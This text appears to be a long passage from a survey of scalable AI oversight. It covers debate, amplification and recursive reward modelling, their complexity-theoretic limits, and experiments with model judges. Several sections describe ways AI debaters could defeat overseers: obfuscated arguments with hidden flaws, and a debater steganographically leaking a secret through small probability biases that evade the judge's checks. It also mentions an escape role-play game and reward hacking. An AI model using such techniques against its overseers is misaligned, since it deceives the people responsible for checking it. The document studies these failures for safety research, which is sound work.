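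For example, to decide a quantified formula with 100 variables, the person asks whether it is true if the first variable is 0 and whether it is true if the first variable is 1. If the first quantifier is "there is", one yes is enough, and if it is "for all", both answers must be yes. Each subquestion leads to two more. After 100 levels, every variable has a value, and the person can evaluate the formula. The tree has 2¹⁰⁰ branches, but each person in it reads at most two answers.

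Recursion of polynomial depth can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE. It can't solve any others, because depth-first search can evaluate the recursion tree in polynomial space, as it does for debates. Irving and colleagues noted that PSPACE can be described both as adversarial games of polynomial length and as recursion of polynomial depth, and they expected debate and amplification to have similar capabilities in theory.

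### One memory cell at a time

Hubinger's version of amplification has no depth limit. He trains M to predict the answer that H would give with M's help, so an optimal model satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M)

for every question q. The ideal that this equation describes is known as HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH": a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on.

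Hubinger's original proof used chains of questions. H has a complete configuration of a computer and needs to know what the program will eventually output. H works out the next configuration, asks M the same question about that one, and repeats M's reply. The chain can be exponentially long, but each question contains the computer's entire memory, so the method works only if that memory is polynomial in size.

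The proof for EXP asks about one cell of memory instead. Suppose a program runs for at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a Turing machine, whose head moves at most one cell at a time. The record for a cell gives its symbol and, if the head is there, the program's internal state. When H has to say what is in cell x at time t, the procedure is:

1. If t is 0, H reads the answer from the input.
2. Otherwise, H asks M what was in cells x − 1, x and x + 1 at time t − 1.
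3. H applies the program's rule to those three records and gives the result.

If the program always finishes with its head on cell 0 and then stays there, H can get the final answer by asking about cell 0 at time 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Each question is short, because x and t take about 1,000 bits each, or roughly 250 characters of text in total. But there are about 10⁶⁰² such questions, and an optimal M must answer all of them correctly. If M got any wrong, H would work out the right answer to the earliest question M got wrong, using M's correct answers about the previous moment, so H's answer would differ from M's.

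The construction closely resembles the grid game used to prove that alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve every problem in EXP. That game can take too many rounds for a polynomial-time judge, but in amplification no one has to follow the whole sequence of steps. Each training example covers a single step, and M's answers connect the steps.

Amplification's higher place in the ranking therefore comes from unlimited depth. With polynomial depth, it would be back at PSPACE with debate.

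### Ratings and predictions

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Ordinary reward modelling trains a system to do work that people rate highly, but some work is too hard to rate. For example, a person judging a fantasy novel would have to read all of it. In the recursive version, an assistant summarises the plot, follows the characters' development and checks the grammar to help the person rate the novel. Developers train the assistant the same way, on tasks easier than writing a novel.

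*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares ordinary reward modelling to NP, because the system proposes something and the person checks it. Each level of assistance adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all", as each extra statement does in debate. Hubinger credits the paper only with NP, although its analogy covers the higher levels too. The paper adds that almost every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only finitely many alternations, and takes this as a sign that the method could cover a very general range of tasks. But such statements can range over infinitely many numbers, so a single unlimited "there is" can express that a program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The remark is therefore about what formulas can express, and a person limited to polynomial time could not evaluate all of them.

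To reach EXP, Hubinger lets H work out an answer with M's help and then reward M according to how close its own answer is. M gets the highest reward by giving exactly H's answer, which leads to the same equation as in amplification. This requires H to consult the model being trained. The 2018 paper allows this, but it also describes training a series of agents, each of which helps the person rate the next. In that case, the depth is the number of agents, and Hubinger's strategy would need exponentially many to cover all of EXP.

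In market making, M predicts what H will conclude, and an adversary tries to change that prediction by presenting arguments. Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is the sum of 3, 9, 4 and 6. M predicts 25. The adversary points out that M also predicts 12 for the first two numbers and 10 for the last two, and that 12 + 10 = 22. H accepts the argument, so M was wrong about what H would conclude. The adversary has no such argument only if M's prediction for every list equals the sum of its predictions for the two halves, down to single numbers, which H can read.

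For EXP, the adversary makes the same kind of argument about cells and time steps. H ignores any argument that lacks the required form. The method depends on arguments that cite M's other predictions, which H accepts without checking. If H accepted only arguments it could check in full, an argument would amount to a short proof, and market making would be closer to NP.

### Pointers to text of any length

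The versions that reach R let messages contain pointers to text of any length, which can contain more pointers, so H never has to read the whole text. Hubinger again runs a program one step at a time, but stores memory as two linked lists, one for each side of the head. Each item in a linked list points to its neighbours, so H can carry out a step by changing a few items near the head, however long the lists are. H then asks M what the program will output from the new configuration.

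If the program is one step from halting, H can see the answer. That determines the answer two steps from the end, then three, and so on. The strategy works for any program that always halts, however much time or memory it takes, so it covers every problem in R.

It doesn't work for the halting problem. If a program runs forever, so does the chain of questions, and H never gets an answer to pass back. M could output yes for every question or no for every question, and either way it would predict H perfectly.

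Pointers save H from reading the text, but the text still has to be stored. A program that used 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells of memory would need far more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe. Irving has said he doubts that R is the right class for market making. He suspects that a more realistic model, with limits on the human data available for training, would give a different result, but he has not worked out such a model.

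### Shallow debate and shallow amplification

The question about where to go on holiday shows an advantage of debate that the ranking leaves out. Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations and the person can reliably compare any two. Debate needs two statements, one in which Alice names a destination and one in which Bob names a better one if he can, so Alice can win only by naming the best destination.

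In amplification, the person could ask for the best destination in each half of the list and compare the two answers. Each half then has to be split again, so the tree has ten levels and 1,023 comparisons. For about a million destinations, the tree would have 20 levels, while the debate would still have two statements and one comparison.

Debate differs from amplification in who chooses what to compare. The Questioner in amplification imitates a person, who may not know which alternative matters, whereas Bob is trying to win the debate, so he looks for the one destination that would defeat Alice's.

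The same difference affects which classes the methods can reach at a given depth. A polynomial-time person can ask only polynomially many subquestions, so a tree with a fixed number of levels contains only polynomially many questions. A polynomial-time algorithm could answer all of them without the model.

| Levels or statements | Amplification by imitation | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | P | One level of the polynomial hierarchy |
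| Polynomially many | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Exponentially many | EXP | EXP, but a polynomial-time judge can't follow it |

Recursive reward modelling is more like debate when the number of levels is fixed, because each agent searches for work that will get a high rating.

Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the Questioner to expose the Answerer's inconsistencies. If the Answerer says Alaska, the Questioner asks about Bali, and the Checker compares the two. The Answerer and Questioner then roughly correspond to Alice and Bob, and the Checker to the judge. Developers could also make debate more like amplification by training the debaters on human-written statements.

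Debate and amplification make similar assumptions about people. Debate assumes that lying to a human judge is harder than refuting a lie. Standard amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie, and it relies on a person to choose the questions. Training the Questioner as an opponent removes that reliance. The methods would still differ in some ways, because debate gives the players one verdict on the whole game, while amplification gives feedback at every step.

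### How much the order means

Debate's place in the ranking is exact, because the depth-first search proves that it can't go beyond PSPACE. Most of the other entries are lower bounds, so those methods may be able to do more. The order is also partly conjecture, because NEXP and R are the only neighbouring classes in the ranking that theorists have proved to be different.

Under Hubinger's definition, amplification may go beyond EXP even without pointers. The argument applies to any problem for which every correct answer, yes or no, has an exponentially long proof that H could check a few symbols at a time. When asked for a symbol in the proof, H repeats M's answer, so M's answers determine the proof. When asked whether a few neighbouring symbols fit together, H says yes if they do and otherwise contradicts M's most likely answer. M can then predict H perfectly only if its proof is valid,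 so every optimal model gives the right answer. Such problems include all of EXP and possibly more. The definition allows H to contradict M deliberately, though nobody would train a real system that way.

A cruder classification ranks amplification and debate equally. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sorts oversight methods by whether a program can check a finished transcript. Both methods produce finite transcripts, so a checker can replay them and always halt. But this shows only that a program can tell whether everyone followed the rules, not how hard a question either method can settle.

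Hubinger's definition also lets H consult M without using any of H's computing time, and his strategies have H trust the replies. In a debate, the judge has to accept a statement only if the opponent doesn't challenge it. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", which proposed recursive reward modelling, left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next. If each answer in a chain of 1,000 had an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, the whole chain would be error-free only about 37% of the time.

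Trusting M also makes circular reasoning possible. M could base a wrong reading of clause 4 of a contract on its reading of clause 9, and its reading of clause 9 on its reading of clause 4. Hubinger's strategies avoid this because every question leads to one about an earlier moment or a program closer to halting. Questions about contracts have no such natural order. In a debate, Bob can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to appear in the transcript.

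The strategies for EXP and R also require H to have a program that solves the problem, even if that program would take far too long to run. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the harder case where H has no description of the computation at all. This would happen if people trained an AI system to do something they didn't know how to do themselves.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment on Hubinger's post that the proofs use these methods to simulate Turing machines, which he doesn't expect anyone to do. He found the original proof for debate more convincing because it works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also the reason for expecting debate to encourage honesty in practice. He added that a polynomial-time algorithm is a poor description of a person. He said he can solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is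 NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P.

Another comment pointed out that an AI system could be very useful without solving anything outside P. For example, it might find a fast way to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine that people could have programmed themselves but hadn't. Ranking oversight methods by complexity class doesn't measure this kind of usefulness.

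Hubinger replied that the proofs are something like analogies that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory. Shah agreed that they were a worthwhile check and compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm would reach the best policy with unlimited data and computing power. He trusts algorithms with such proofs more, although no real system meets those conditions. Whether arguments about optimal models apply to machines people could build is a separate dispute.

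Irving thinks the classes matter because people are unreliable. Other things being equal, he expects a method that reaches a higher class to better help people notice problems. But he considers a method interesting only if its result relativises. Without this condition, an interactive proof with one prover would rank equally with debate, at PSPACE.

Amplification meets the condition if oracle queries have polynomial length. When a step in the program depends on a query, H asks M for each symbol of the query, sends the full query to the oracle, and uses the reply to work out what the cell contains. H never needs the value of a polynomial at a point such as (5, 7).

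Irving's condition is too strict for questions that a program can define exactly. Guan and colleagues describe earlier work on training models to give an answer and an interactive proof that it is correct, for computations that already have such proofs. The single-prover protocols that do relativise cover only certain kinds of computation, so it is not obvious where to rank them by complexity class.

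Irving also noted that a model with a deterministic judge can't show how well different methods cope with human error. In Go, a player who is behind may start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A losing debater may similarly try a bold lie, hoping the judge will make a mistake. Irving and colleagues suggested discouraging this by having the judge give scores instead of naming a winner, and Irving later raised the possibility of using more than two debaters. Such changes could matter a lot with human judges but make no difference to a judge who never makes mistakes.

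## Theorems about debaters with limited computing power

The theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes that Bob can always work out which part of Alice's argument is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people debating physics questions often couldn't do this. A dishonest debater could build an argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which had to be wrong, without either debater knowing which. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

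### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose the question is whether a 617-digit number N is prime, and N is in fact the product of two primes of similar size. A computer can discover that N isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if an odd number p is prime, then dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, the remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime. Tests used in practice refine this idea and are fast even for very large numbers.

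Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. A number that isn't prime has a divisor no larger than its square root, so she makes two claims:

1. No number from 2 to X divides N.
2. No number from X + 1 to √N divides N.

Exactly one of these is false, because N's smaller prime factor is in one of the two ranges. Bob has run the test, so he knows that Alice is lying. But to choose the false claim reliably at every stage, he would have to find the factor, and no known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, which she can do even though she doesn't know the factor either. After about 1,000 halvings, the chance that he has picked the false claim every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

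A Bob with unlimited computing power would factor N and pick the false half every time, which is why the 2018 theorem still holds.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, since Bob might persuade the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F. If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first is. She then splits both assertions in the same way, using new statements B and C:

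- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of these four is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, Alice has about a million assertions, only one of them false.

The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. If Alice has a correct argument with a million steps, a dishonest Bob can say that it contains a mistake he can't locate. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument. If the judge checks one step, that step will be right in the correct argument and almost certainly right in the obfuscated one.

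Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust only arguments that random checking would expose if they were wrong. Random checking can do this if the argument is short enough for the debaters to go through all of it, or if it would take many mistakes to overturn the conclusion. Later theorems cover both cases.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* deals with arguments that the debaters can go through in full. Its definition of a debate protocol specifies three costs: the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle that stands for human judgement. A protocol settles a problem if two conditions hold:

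- If the answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- If the answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning to at most s, whatever she does.

Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, but the honest one must win within the stated running time. The definition formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A protocol is doubly-efficient if the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work, ideally asking only a constant number of questions.

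The paper gives three such protocols. In the table, the computation takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, and each question to a person is l bits long. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. The table omits constant factors, except in the entries "at most 1".

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | T log T | S log T | At most 1 |
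| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| Noisy judgement | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The first theorem uses the midpoint protocol again, this time for computations that the debaters have enough computing power to run. Alice runs the program once and keeps a record, so she can give its true state at the midpoint of any section. Bob reruns the section in dispute, which halves in length each round, so his total work is also proportional to the program's running time T. If a program takes a million steps and uses 10,000 bits of memory, the debate needs 20 halvings and the judge reads about 200,000 bits.

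In the best single-prover protocol known when the paper appeared, the judge's running time is proportional to S² times some logarithmic factors. In this example S² is 100 million, which is more than the number of steps in the computation. That protocol also fails if the computation queries a black box.

With cross-examination, the judge's work no longer depends on how much memory the program uses, because the judge reads only a 20-bit pointer and the few bits relevant to the disputed step.

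Alice can also propose a solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each part. The debate is then about whether the solution passes a check that people could have carried out. The theorem counts the work of defending the solution but not the work of finding it.

Once training is over, the debates continue without people, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When people disagree

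The first two protocols assume that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each question. The third lets the oracle say yes with some probability, such as the share of people who would call a study flawed. For each bit of the computation, the debaters do the following:

1. Alice states the probability that the bit is 1.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
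3. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if her figure is close enough to theirs.

If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict. Neither debater can rig the random choice, because the sum is evenly spread between 0 and 1 if at least one debater picks at random.

Suppose Alice is reviewing studies and says that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects and only half of the people asked find a flaw, Alice loses. But the judge can't detect very small errors, and many small errors together can change the result. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of a final yes by less than Kδ.

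For example, suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, and 99.9% of people would call each one fair. One program picks a clause at random and reports one person's opinion of it. If every probability rises by 0.1 percentage points to 100%, the chance that the program reports "fair" also rises by 0.1 points, so K can be close to 1. Another program gets one person's opinion of every clause and returns yes only if all the answers are "fair". It returns yes about 37% of the time, but the same 0.1-point rise would increase that to 100%, a change of 63 points, so K is more than 600.

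The number of questions grows as K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below √T. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires Alice's probability to be right to within about 1/600 and the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. The number of answers doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but no developer could collect so many human judgements for a single debate. The proof assistant Lean has checked a version of the proof with different constants.

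### The price of a transcript people can check

Doubly-efficient debate covers only computations that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript. These are polynomial-time computations that can consult human judgement, possibly with a proposed solution to check. If P, NP and PSPACE are all different, this class is far smaller than PSPACE.

Meeting the requirement can also take a lot of computation for problems that an AI system solves quickly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned shortcuts from its training data, so that it needs far fewer steps than an argument a person could follow. If the model takes 1,000 steps and justifying each one to a person takes 1,000 more, the full transcript has about a million steps.

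Alice could instead write out her own 1,000 steps and justify only the one Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000 steps. But this makes obfuscation possible again, because Alice can rely on answers that neither debater knows, and Bob may have to work through all 1,000 justifications to find the false one.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the example about primes, he could multiply two primes he chose himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she bluffs. This works only if Bob can invent questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. He can't do this for some problems, such as proof-of-work puzzles. Solving one means finding an input that makes a scrambling function produce a prescribed output, and inventing one with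 a known solution is also hard.

### Letting Bob be unsure

The alternative is to accept long arguments if a few mistakes can't overturn them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) does this with a protocol, first released in 2025, in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one whose probability she says is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. At the end, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a person's answer. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true, and Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him. However, Bob can also spread small doubts over a correct argument, so an honest Alice needs an argument that is ρ-stable: if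 each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. (The July 2026 version corrected the definition of stability after some of the authors found an error in the original theorem.) The protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy has to be tailored to hers. The bound on the computation Bob needs also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, so q has to be small.

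### How many mistakes it takes

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some claim, and lists 66 that she says do. If most of the papers don't support the claim, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding a mistake. But if Alice lists only 50 papers, a single mistake could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

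The sensitivity of Alice's argument is 66/17, or about 4, in the first case and 50 in the second. In the general definition, which query complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. Each of the 66 papers in the first case can have a weight of 1/17, while each of the 50 in the second needs a weight of 1.

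The debate goes like this:

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers have to support the claim under a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
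4. After d rounds, a person checks the one answer that is left.

If Alice's claim is false, her false answers have a total weight of at least 1, out of at most ρ for all her answers. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer in each round, and at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false answer at the end. The table gives ρᵈ for three rounds of 99 subclaims each, with sensitivities rounded up.

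| Rule | Alice's answers | Sensitivity | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 of 99 true | 2 | 8 |
| Majority | 66 of 99 true | 4 | 64 |
| Majority | 50 of 99 true | 50 | 125,000 |
| All must be true | 99 of 99 true | 99 | 970,299 |

The last figure is the number of leaves in the whole tree of subclaims. With a limit of 4, the search takes about 64 samples instead. However, 64 debates would catch a lie only about 63% of the time. Catching it 99% of the time takes 293 debates, each with one human check.

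Alice gives 297 answers in each debate, or about 87,000 in total. With doubly-efficient debate on the same tree, the debaters would need only one human check but would have to work through all 970,299 leaves.

Bob doesn't need to know anything about the papers. In the majority example, a short program could play his part, so the result wouldn't depend on a second AI model being honest or capable. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, and Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice. Both are improvements on prover-estimator debate.

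The sensitivity limit blocks the obfuscated argument about primes, because Alice loses if she divides the range into many parts and claims that none contains a factor. Repeatedly halving the range has a sensitivity of only 2, but then she needs about 1,000 rounds, and running 2¹⁰⁰⁰ debates is no more practical than factoring N.

But the limit also blocks honest arguments of the same form. A mathematical proof is wrong if any step is wrong, so a correct proof with a million steps is as sensitive to a single error as an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

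The condition resembles the robustness that Chen and colleagues require in their single-prover protocols. In the earlier example about a million complaints, where 10% of the answers must be false to reverse the majority, their robustness condition guarantees a sensitivity of at most 10. The actual sensitivity is 6, because Bob needs to sample only the 600,000 complaints that Alice says are justified. Chen and colleagues also need a description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice divide up each claim as the debate reaches it.

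### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better on the same tree of subclaims if human judgement is a black box. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree and can ask the oracle m questions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ wherever a claim divides into subclaims, then changing some of the oracle's answers can reverse the final result while changing the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ.

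The proof extends the argument about a contract with one unfair clause. Many different sets of changed answers would reverse the result, and the checker can't ask about every set often, so at least one set must be very likely to escape notice. In the example with 66 of 99 papers and three rounds, a checker must ask at least 58 questions to be right 99% of the time. The 293 debates above are about five times that minimum.

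The bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question, because the bound also includes Bob's predictions of what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, he may have to make a prediction for every leaf. The proof also assumes that every leaf has a different question. If all the leaves had the same question, a single answer would settle the debate.

A better protocol would have to assume something about how human judgements are related, or allow only some kinds of argument. Li and colleagues also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. They leave open how to do either.

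### Accurate answers that carry a message

These theorems are about which debater wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what else Alice can do while winning. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she selects evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked her about the cause.

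Their theorems concern the noisy-judgement protocol, which lets Alice's probabilities be slightly wrong. If she knows a yes-or-no secret, she can add a small amount Δ to every probability she states when the secret is yes, and subtract Δ when it is no. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150K, her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what the computation itself would give. When K is 1, the limit on Δ is about 0.04 percentage points.

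Such a small bias is invisible in any one step, but it accumulates over a long debate. Detecting that a coin is biased by Δ takes about 1/Δ² tosses, and likewise the information about the secret in a debate of T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript reveals most of the secret. With K at 1 and the largest permitted bias, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 6 million steps. (This theorem assumes that the true probability at every step is between 1% and 99%.)

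The protocol rewards Alice only for winning, so she loses almost nothing by sending the message, and even a slight interest in sending it could be enough to make her do so. Holland and colleagues note that penalising inaccurate probabilities may not stop her if she values the hidden aim more than avoiding the penalty. The judge in doubly-efficient debate doesn't have to read the whole transcript and might never see the message, but an auditor or anyone else who uses the records later still could.

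As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to the average error over the last W steps as well as to single errors. He can then expose a steady bias of about 1/(d√W), which shrinks as W grows. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when the answer is yes, while an Alice with a larger steady bias wins less than 1% of the time. But the check would miss a bias that alternates between positive and negative, because its average is close to zero.

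Even a steady bias can stay just below the new limit, and the information it reveals is then proportional to T/(d²W). To keep that amount fixed as debates get longer, the window must grow in proportion to T. The judge would then have to check more steps in a longer debate, which doubly-efficient debate was meant to avoid.

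## Experiments with human judges and trained models

The theorems assume that debaters find winning moves and that judges always carry out the last check correctly. Experiments can show how closely real debaters and judges match these assumptions. They can also test whether honest debaters tend to win, whether extra rounds help, and how results change as the debaters' advantage over the judge grows. Most experiments address only one or two of these questions.

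### Debates about handwritten digits

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on a game small enough for a computer to search, so play came close to optimal. Two debaters see an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, does not. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing a pixel until the judge has seen four or six, and the judge then picks whichever of the two digits it rates more likely. The debaters can choose misleading pixels but can't lie about a pixel's value.

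Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance on randomly chosen pixels. The debaters needed no training, because a search program chose each pixel after exploring 10,000 possible continuations of the debate and using the judge to determine their outcomes. The table shows how often the judge identified the correct digit from random pixels and how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits first |
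|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the third column, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit. In the last column, the liar must name one false digit before anyone reveals a pixel. The liar can pick the best of the nine possible lies, but this commitment still accounts for about two thirds of the total gain with four pixels and half with six. An honest debater who knows the lie can use every pixel to refute it. The rule against switching from Alaska to Hawaii in the holiday debate has the same purpose.

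Even with near-optimal play, the honest debater lost on about 11% of the images with six pixels. Most of the successful lies were 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let the debaters reveal only pixels that weren't black. Without it, an honest debater could have shown a black pixel where an 8 would be white. Under the theorem, the designer can choose a judge and a format that suit the problem, but in this experiment a slightly unsuitable format let some lies succeed. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't show how well the judge would have done with one helper instead of two opponents.

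Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. In informal games, they found lying extremely difficult. A liar who called the cat's green eye a blade of grass had to explain why there was no green just above or below it, and the argument continued until a single pixel could settle it.

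### Stories that the judge can't read

Experiments with language came next. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says the team hired half of New York University's debate team and that judges did significantly better with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' mistakes in the consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

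Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 with language models as the debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the consultants did. This is consistent with the idea that stronger play in debate favours honesty. But *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which is a problem for the comparison. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters against each other. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and consultancy brought no such improvement.

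In all these experiments, the debaters could read something the judge could not. The judge in the theorem can read the whole question but lacks the computing power to answer it. In 2024, Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind let the judge see everything, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which is simpler than exposing a flaw in an argument.

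### A wider gap between debaters and judge

The theorem puts no limit on how far the debaters' abilities can exceed the judge's. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a growing gap in four games between an overseer and an adversary. One was debate, with the judge as overseer. The others were the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors hidden in computer programs, and Wargames, a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer.

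Engels and colleagues gave each language model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role it played. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower than the opponent wins about 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

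On a set of factual questions, more capable models made better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests that a good judge could withstand very persuasive debaters. Under the theorem, however, stronger debaters should also allow the same judge to settle harder questions, and the experiment showed no such benefit.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often models could successfully oversee a system 400 Elo points above them in general ability, with help from a chain of intermediate models if that improved the odds. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for Wargames. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge who picked one of the two sides at random would be right half the time.

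In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, said whether the solution was right and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged. The version without debate had no critic. The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

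| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

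The two smallest differences could easily be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues used a simpler prompt.

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results. It was wider in the second row than in the first, but only the first pair benefited from debate. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of checking either debater's claims. The judge in the theorem always performs the final check, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that skips it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish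 a general rule.

### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that works well at first may fail once the debaters learn its weaknesses in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems. One debater, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, criticises it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob gets the rest. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

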